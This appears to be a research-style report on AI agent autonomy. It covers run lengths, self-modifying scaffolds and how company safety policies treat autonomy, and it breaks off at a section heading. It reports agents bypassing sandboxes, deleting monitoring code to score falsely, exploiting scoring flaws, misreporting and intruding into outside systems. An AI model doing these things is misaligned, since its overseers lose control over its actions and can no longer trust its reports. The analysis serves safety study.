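An agent that can act and pay without asking can also keep working after its user has gone home. In early 2026, only about one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than 45 minutes. By November, METR had found that public models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That second figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the models ran.

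### Three measures of length

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty. It is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Running time is how long the agent works by the clock. The time between human inputs is how long it works before a person next answers a question, approves something or changes the instructions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent at 2:00 to move a program to a new database, a job that would take an experienced engineer ten hours. At 2:40 the agent asks which of two date formats to keep. The developer answers at once, and the agent finishes at 3:30. The task length was ten hours by METR's measure, the running time was 90 minutes, and the longest stretch without human input was 50 minutes. Running time can also exceed task length. An agent that watches a computing job overnight and restarts it after a crash may run for ten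 hours while doing work that would take a person ten minutes.

Press reports sometimes confuse how long a task would take a person with how long an agent worked on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's own researchers use agents, found that over half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those hours were an estimate of how long a person would take, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours", which would mean far longer runs.

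### METR's time horizon

METR has skilled people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The models in METR's original study had no time limit, so the result does not measure how long they ran.

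*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, while the longest horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour.

The trend is more certain than any single figure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR researcher Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long these would take a person more often than for shorter ones. METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more that January, but still had only 31.

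ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the trend to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

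A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for leaving an agent unattended. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of human-equivalent work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under nine hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real models may not follow this curve, but someone who wants a reliable result has to choose a task much shorter than the horizon.

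Everyday work is also less tidy than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's data on its own research with benchmark trends. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating the benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the extrapolation was for the best models and the internal data was for the models OpenAI's researchers were actually using. When Naam matched the models, the ratio fell to 33. Researchers may also make vague or impossible requests, while a test contains only tasks that METR can score.

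Using the same OpenAI data, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area. An agent's time horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long it can be trusted with a particular job.

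### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's study of approvals and interruptions in Claude Code also provides the most direct data on how long an agent works between human inputs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, but the 99.9th rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, which Anthropic tentatively attributed to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

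At the time, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Anthropic warned against comparing this directly with its own figure of 42 minutes, because METR measures how long isolated test tasks take humans, while Anthropic measured clock time with real users. Anthropic still thought people were giving the model less independence than it could handle, and called this a "deployment overhang".

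The data cover only interactive sessions, in which a person starts a conversation with the agent. They exclude scheduled jobs and other runs with nobody present, where the longest unattended work is most likely to happen.

Newer figures from OpenAI show people giving agents larger jobs. According to *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI described these estimates as directional. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of users ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That is only possible with several agents running at once, so the total doesn't show how long any one of them ran unattended.

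By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The total amount of agent work can also grow without individual runs getting longer. The research organisation Epoch AI examined code contributions to Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an unaided person more than 24 hours.

### The longest runs that developers reported

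Developers have publicised individual runs that lasted much longer than the turns in Anthropic's data. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited a customer, Rakuten, whose agent had spent seven hours restructuring a piece of software. That September, OpenAI reported runs of more than seven hours for GPT-5-Codex, and two weeks later Anthropic reported more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November, OpenAI said GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours. In January 2026, Cursor described a group of agents that spent nearly a week writing a web browser.

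These were demonstrations of what a product could do, and companies have little reason to advertise runs that went wrong. The durations are also hard to compare. The thirty hours may include time spent waiting for tests to finish, and Cursor's week was the length of a project that many agents shared. The companies still presented duration as a selling point in their announcements.

### Why no launch raised the question

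Anthropic noted that the 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. If better models alone had caused the rise, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch. It suggested that experienced users were coming to trust the tool, attempting more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product. Similarly, the success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

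The smooth curve doesn't rule out an effect from new models. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which softens any jump, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. A better model may also finish the same work faster, which shortens turns even as people give it harder tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the chart as showing a dip when the user base surged, then a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released.

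Nobody had to approve the increase in run length from 25 minutes to 45. Developers review models before launching them, and someone has to build a new tool, such as a browser, and switch it on. But runs can get longer without either step, because the same agent with the same permissions takes more steps when a user gives it a bigger job. Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, which means that no single one clearly controls it.

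A go or no-go decision would have required someone to choose a time limit in advance and watch for agents reaching it. Anthropic was already collecting the data, but it treated the gap between what models could do and what users allowed as unused potential. A more cautious developer might have treated that gap as a safety margin.

### What changes when a run gets longer

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*, so even a small error rate makes a long enough task likely to fail. The third column assumes that the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors.

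| Number of steps | Chance of success at 99% per step | Chance of success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten because they are familiar, but fails at 10% of steps on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, but about 90% of 100-step runs would succeed instead of 37%. Clustering makes the typical run safer, but it also makes bad runs much worse, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may build on the misunderstanding for hours.

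The table also shows why a modest gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the runs people attempt. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and raising the per-step rate to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A short task would probably include none, but at the same rate a run of 500 tool calls would include about four. If the run were unattended, a person would learn of them only afterwards, when it would be too late to undo any mistakes.

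Reviewing an agent's work after the fact is hard. A person who returns to ten hours of finished work will probably read the agent's summary first, and that summary may be incomplete, as was the report from the OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens. Running several agents at once makes review harder, because a researcher with three agent-workdays of output cannot check it all in a day and do anything else.

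Long runs also take agents into situations that nobody considered when writing the instructions. Claude Code often asks the user what to do. On the most complex tasks it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and 12% of its stops were to request missing passwords or access. If the user is asleep, an agent that lacks a password has to wait, give up or look for another way in. Waiting becomes less useful the longer the agent is expected to work alone.

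The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems in July 2026 had been working for days before an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion lasted five days and involved roughly 17,600 actions. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when their tasks appeared impossible.

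### Limits on duration

Some developers and customers limit how long an agent can work. For example, WebGPT had a cap on browsing actions, ChatGPT's first code interpreter had a session timeout, and Amazon's cloud customers can set time limits. Such limits keep costs down and free up computers. Setting one for safety would require evidence about how quickly the risk grows while an agent runs unattended.

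It is unclear whether any regulator has set a maximum running time for general-purpose agents. Anthropic's argument against requiring approval for every action would also apply to a required hourly check-in, which a user could satisfy by clicking a button without looking at the work.

A more basic difficulty is choosing what unit to set the limit in. A limit in hours would become looser as models got faster. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so an hour's run could contain 2.5 times as much activity. A limit for each agent would not restrain a user who starts ten of them. A limit in human-equivalent time would reflect the amount of work better, but people can only estimate it, often after the work is done.

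A limit on steps between reviews would be easier to justify. If an agent makes an average of one unrepaired error per thousand steps, a customer willing to accept a 10% chance of such an error between reviews would need to review the work about every 105 steps. The customer would have to measure the error rate on similar work and shorten the interval for actions that are hard to undo. This would be feasible for routine jobs such as updating software packages, but nobody knows the error rate in advance for unfamiliar jobs, where a limit would matter most.

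Any limit on a single run also depends on what counts as one run. Many scaffolds save notes so that an agent can continue in a new session. If that session starts automatically, a per-session limit resets even though the agent is still doing the same work.

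## When did agents begin to rewrite their own scaffolds?

When an agent saves notes for its next session, it makes a small change to the software that will run it later. Some agents go much further and write new tools for themselves or edit the code that calls the model. By October 2023, about six months after AutoGPT appeared, researchers had GPT-4 rewriting a short scaffold program. Systems that rewrote whole coding agents followed in 2025, and in August 2026 a company launched a coding scaffold that it called self-improving.

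### Four kinds of self-modification

People use "self-improvement" for several practices that carry different risks:

| Practice | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saving notes or skills | Text or procedures that later sessions can load | An agent records how to run a project's tests |
| Editing the scaffold | The tools, instructions or code that govern later actions | An agent rewrites its own file-editing tool |
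| Searching over scaffolds | A whole collection of versions, which tests compare | A program produces 80 variants of a coding agent and builds on the promising ones |
| Helping to train a successor | The weights of a new model | An agent writes training code or checks a training run |

Only the last practice changes model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

An agent's notes and its scaffold edits can overlap. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) draws the line at reusable procedures, so an agent that only adds to a log has not revised its scaffold, but one that learns a procedure or changes its memory rules may have. The paper also reserves "self-improvement" for gains established by comparison, so an agent that rewrites its instructions every night does not qualify until someone tests the old and new versions on the same tasks and finds a gain.

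### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can take its own code as input.

To do this, it needs a score for improvers. The researchers gave each improver *n* tasks, each with a starting solution *sᵢ* and a scoring rule *uᵢ*, and averaged the scores of the solutions it produced:

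*û(I) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(I(sᵢ))*

In each round, the current improver takes its own code as input, prompts the model for rewrites and scores them with *û*. The version it returns becomes the improver for the next round.

The main task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten binary digits, some of which had wrong labels. The average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver that GPT-4 developed on this task also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. It scored 75.1% on a type of logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6%.

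Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would leave a safety measure alone. The original code ran candidate programs in a sandbox. Of 10,000 rewrites, 0.42% appeared to bypass the sandbox, and the rate was 0.46% when a comment in the code warned against changing the sandbox setting. The comments in the rewritten code typically gave efficiency as the reason.

Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. They also doubted that the resulting scaffolds were better than ones experts wrote by hand.

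### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Goedel Machines* sets out the theory, but such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system works as follows:

1. An archive begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite files.
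2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which creates a new agent.
5. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

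The rule in step 2 gives each agent a weight of *s/(1 + n)*, where *n* is its number of working offspring and *s* rises steeply with its score. An agent that solves half its tasks has an *s* of 0.5, so its weight is 0.5 with no offspring and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks starts at about 0.05, which gives it a small chance of being selected. This matters because a poor version sometimes contains an idea that later proves useful.

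The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. In one important but mundane edit, a descendant added a command that replaces one exact passage. Other versions began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

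| Version | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| System always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench gain was still nearly two-thirds as large. The full run, in which improved agents did the editing, gained 11 points more, which is evidence that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves. But the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the other, so extra computing may explain some of the difference.

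The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original scaffold. The agent from the Polyglot run, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised two Claude models' scores by just over one point each. Some of its changes may have fixed problems that only o3-mini had.

A similar system, described a month earlier in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), went from 17% to 53% on another sample of SWE-bench Verified. Much of its early progress came from editing files faster, and it struggled to come up with ideas that were both new and feasible.

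### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for deciding what to change next, and the agents could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, put that procedure inside the program that the agent edits.

The researchers then tested whether the procedure itself had improved. They let it develop on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Then they froze it and gave it 50 attempts to produce a program for a new task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median score was 0.63, while the original procedure scored zero. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.62, and transferring only the program that did the earlier tasks gave 0.10.

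This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving programs. However, the starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. In a longer run, where the procedure could keep changing, systems that started with the transferred program reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

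Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Their company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing such an agent by hand. They spent eight days using it to rewrite a simpler agent, and accepted a rewrite only if it scored better on data that the simpler agent could not see. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed. The simpler agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the hand-built agent's 0.749, and its final version matched or beat the hand-built agent on four outside tests.

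Every version had the same budget for each task, so extra spending does not explain the gain. On a separate set of tasks, the final version exploited flaws in scoring 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting agent.

### Safeguards and approval

A scaffold often contains the tools that people use to monitor the agent, so an agent that can edit its scaffold may be able to disable them. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which researchers tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tool calls. The scaffold added markers to its records to help detect invented results. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and received a perfect score without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code that checked for it.

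In these experiments, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access. They monitored the changes, kept a complete history so they could go back to an earlier version, and did not use the resulting agents for real software development. The Hyperagents team used similar protections and also published its logs. These are sensible precautions for a research project, but they depend on keeping the sandbox and the scoring system outside the agent's reach.

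According to its ethics statement, the Darwin Gödel Machine did not need approval from an institutional review board, the kind of committee that oversees research on people, because the work involved no human subjects. The university system for refusing a study therefore did not address whether a program should rewrite itself. The ethics statement for the Self-Taught Optimizer and the safety discussion in *Hyperagents* weigh the risks, but neither names a person or committee that gave permission.

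Zelikman and colleagues justified going ahead by arguing that it was better to see problems first with GPT-4 in a simple setting than with stronger models in real use. Anthropic made a similar argument for releasing computer use early. Neither argument identifies a result that should stop the next step.

The Hyperagents team described a possible threshold, which is whether agents can change how the system selects or evaluates them. Its main experiments did not allow this, partly for safety. But the team had already run preliminary tests in which agents changed the selection process, and it called further work in this direction promising. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the agents.

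### From experiments to products

A coding agent may not need new permission to modify itself. If its instructions or skills are in a folder it can write to, it can change them with its ordinary file-editing tool. To prevent this, someone has to block the agent's write access to those files.

Some developers now advertise self-modification as a feature. In August 2026, Prime Intellect launched Prime Agent, an open-source coding scaffold. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas objected that designers usually set an agent's prompts, skills and memory in advance, so these never adapt to what the agent learns while running. They reported that Prime Agent scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. That score does not show how much self-modification helped, because it combines the effects of a strong model, the scaffold's original design and any changes the agent made.

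In other systems, self-editing looks like routine maintenance. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes an agent that looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes to its scaffold and keeps only those that pass tests for new faults. With three different models, its success rate on tasks it had not used to develop these changes rose by 14 to 21 percentage points. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent was the first software agent to keep revising its scaffold, especially its tools, while it worked.

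Lower costs give companies another reason to adopt the practice. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports that an automated search for better scaffolds cut model costs by about a third without a noticeable loss of performance. A manager could approve such a search to save money without discussing self-improvement.

Coding agents also help to build their successors. Weco used its production agent to write a competing agent. OpenAI's agents check training runs, and Epoch AI's data suggest that they also help develop Codex. In these cases employees still decide what to release, whereas an agent might edit its own instructions overnight without any human decision.

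### What the gains show about recursive self-improvement

People worried about this threshold long before language models existed. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. Zelikman and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky, who in 1966 described a real capacity for self-improvement in programs as a threshold and warned that "once it is crossed, the world will not be the same."

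When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, each improvement could make the next one larger or faster, until people can no longer check the changes. Some researchers have argued that developers should never build agents that write and run their own code. An internet connection or a payment card can also be dangerous, but neither by itself makes an agent better at obtaining more tools or access.

However, improvement does not have to run away. Suppose the first round adds *g*, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain cannot exceed *g/(1 − r)*. For example, if the first round adds 10 points and *r* is one half, the system gains at most 20 points however long it runs. Improvement runs away only if *r* stays at 1 or above.

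The published experiments do not show self-improvement speeding up. Weco's seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster over time. The hand-built agent did all the rewriting in that run, so the experiment could not show whether better agents would have found improvements faster. The researchers later gave the rewriting job to one of the new agents. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was better at this than the hand-built agent, and more runs were too expensive.

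*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against rapid compounding. The researchers had seven models write scaffold updates and measured how much the updates helped other models. On each of three benchmarks, the gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote updates about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. In one case the two wrote essentially the same procedure, and either version let an Opus agent solve a task it had previously failed.

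If stronger models write only slightly better updates, a better agent will not greatly speed up the next round. The strongest models also had less to gain. On SWE-bench Verified, updates added up to 19.3 points for a mid-range model but 2.6 for Opus 4.6, which was already close to the ceiling. But the study covered skills, prompts and memories, and editing source code may depend more on a model's ability. GPT-3.5's failures in the Self-Taught Optimizer suggest that it requires at least a minimum level of ability.

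Test scores can also exaggerate progress. Lee (2026), in *RRSI*, found gains of up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to develop a scaffold, but at most 4.7 on different kinds of tasks, even with a method designed to prevent overfitting. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that a high score does not always identify the agent whose descendants will improve most. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, but the systems used different models, so the difference could come from the models rather than the method.

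Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has yet demonstrated unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The scaffold experiments kept the models' weights fixed, so they don't show what would happen if agents also improved the models. Agents that could also train their models might raise the limits that a fixed model imposes.

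### Self-editing and faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a written threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the company said in November 2026 that it had met it. That threshold concerns the pace of progress, which doesn't have to change when an agent edits its scaffold. GPT-4 rewrote its improver in 2023, and a small open model can write useful skills today, but neither necessarily makes AI research noticeably faster.

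Research can also speed up without self-editing. A laboratory could run thousands of agents with scaffolds they cannot change, and have them write code, test ideas and analyse results for the next model. A ban on self-editing would do little to slow that laboratory down, and a rule about the pace of research would probably not cover an agent that deletes part of its own monitoring system.

Rules that apply only when a developer retrains a model have a similar gap. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues that audits should also follow changes to the scaffold, because new tools and tests can expand what an agent does without changing its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it. The recommendation does not depend entirely on the result, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had already changed their abilities and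 their monitoring without any change to the model. Audits could start with the version history developers already keep for their code, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

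## Could any of these steps have triggered a company policy or a law?

Most of the seven steps had little chance of triggering a policy or law, because they gave existing models new ways to act, and most rules for advanced AI apply to a model and its abilities. But some company policies have clauses about autonomy or access, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met one of its thresholds.

### How a frontier safety policy works

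A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for its own most capable models. It names capability thresholds, describes how to test for them and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets out such a procedure in detail. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would apply it as follows:

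1. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested thoroughly. It qualifies if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, has risen fourfold. It also qualifies if six months of improvements, such as fine-tuning, have accumulated.
2. If it qualifies, they work out how someone could misuse the model and test a version without its refusal training. They also forecast how much its results will improve before the next round of tests.
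3. They write a report arguing that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument succeeds.
4. If it fails, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold. The model then needs stronger protection against misuse and theft.
5. If Anthropic cannot provide that protection or an equivalent stopgap, it must withdraw the model, and in some cases delete its weights.

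Anthropic has to show that the model is below the threshold, so doubt counts against the model. The procedure meets more of the five conditions for a go or no-go decision than any of the product launches did. It sets a threshold, specifies the kind of evidence required, gives two officers the power to refuse, and produces a written record. It is weakest on consequences, since no outside body could enforce it in 2024.

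The testers are supposed to give the model whatever scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have. They are trying to measure something close to what Sharkey and colleagues call its absolute capabilities. If they succeed, connecting the model to a new tool later should not change the result, because they already assumed the model would have that tool.

Like Anthropic's check on computer use, this approach works better for dangerous knowledge than for dangers that come from the access itself. Testers may also fail to anticipate a scaffold that someone builds a year later. Under the 2024 rules, giving a model a browser or payment card would not by itself make it "notably more capable", although the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a new assessment at any time.

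### The seven steps under these policies

WebGPT, ChatGPT's browser and code interpreter, and AutoGPT all came before the three companies' policies. Anthropic's first policy took effect in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Anthropic (2023) also said that its new commitments mainly concerned future models and did not change current uses of Claude.

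The table compares each step with the nearest rule in any of the three companies' policies, including rules that came later.

| Candidate threshold | Nearest rule | Could the step have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | Only if browsing greatly raised the model's ability in those areas |
| Code execution | The same thresholds | Only if running code had that effect |
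| Unsupervised multi-step action | Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test and OpenAI's 2023 "model autonomy" category | Yes, if the model had the abilities listed, but removing approval prompts would not count |
| Acting in people's accounts | Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI with extensive access to sensitive assets | Only if the access could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe |
| Spending money | Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy threshold, for a model that acquires resources to run copies of itself | No, if a person supplies the card and the budget |
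| Long unattended runs | Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for tasks that take a person two to eight hours | Partly: harder tasks would lead to more tests, but longer running time would not |
| Self-modifying scaffolds | Thresholds for automated AI research | Only if self-editing helped automate research or greatly sped it up |

None of the seven steps had its own threshold in these rules. An agent could gain a login, a payment card and permission to work overnight without triggering any rule, as long as nobody thought the combination made a catastrophe more likely.

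A new product can still trigger a company policy, as ChatGPT agent did when OpenAI applied precautionary biological safeguards to it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new models and agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers significant changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including major new features, if they could make the earlier safety reports out of date. OpenAI therefore had a rule that could reopen the assessment of a released model when it gained a new way to act. But the assessment would still be about the severe risks on the framework's list, which doesn't include errors such as sending the wrong email.

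### How the policies handled autonomy

Anthropic's first policy assigned a model to AI Safety Level 3 if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic would test autonomy with tasks that required the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive without human help. A model that succeeded at half of the tasks overall would reach Level 3. Anthropic would count what the model could do with tools and scaffolds, as long as the extra work cost less than 1% of what the model cost to train.

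Level 3 required intensive testing by experts before release, and security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities.

The October 2024 revision removed this trigger. Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require Level 3. Anthropic explained that it had adopted the original threshold while still learning about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities did not need Level 3 protection at the levels it first considered.

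The revision took effect on October 15, one week before Anthropic released the model that could operate a computer. There is no evidence that the company changed the rule to permit the release, and a model that failed most everyday computer tasks would probably also have failed a test of whether it could survive on its own. But after the revision, later and better computer-using models no longer faced an autonomy threshold with automatic consequences.

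In its place, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A 1,000-fold rise in one year, which is roughly two years of growth at that rate (35²), would count as dramatic acceleration.

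Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists automating an entry-level researcher's work and dramatic acceleration as separate thresholds. The first required Level 3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The second required at least Level 4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. The policy also kept the checkpoint. METR's later time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 falls within the checkpoint's range, although the checkpoint does not specify how often a model must succeed.

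OpenAI made a similar change. Its 2023 framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each from low to critical and could deploy a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped model autonomy as a category but still tracks one part of it, AI self-improvement, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are now "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds that would delay a release.

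OpenAI reserved the tracked list for risks that were, among other things, plausible, severe and measurable. Long-range autonomy is hard to measure, as the dispute over time horizons shows, so moving it off the list made some sense. But OpenAI made the change in the spring of 2025, between the launches of Operator and ChatGPT agent, when it was giving its models much more freedom to act.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The February 2025 revision dropped autonomy as a separate area and introduced levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model is aware and stealthy enough to undermine human control. These levels are closer to the danger that originally worried researchers, but a product manager adding a feature would be less likely to notice reaching one.

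### A threshold that depends on access

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the newer versions come closer to covering affordances. The July 2026 version has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting autonomously and deceptively. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

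Giving a model more access could push it over this threshold without any change to its weights. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. It could later arise in governments and other high-stakes settings. A personal agent with access to one customer's inbox would not meet the threshold, but a product that gave one model access to millions of inboxes might be harder to rule out.

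The same policy weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. Its table separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. For the threshold on access, Anthropic plans to publish a report describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, perhaps by restricting what they can reach and reviewing their code.

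The rules for these reports also contain a trigger based on use. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model affects its earlier risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies. This is a rare rule about what a developer lets a model do, but it only requires an explanation after the model is in use and doesn't require permission beforehand.

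### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

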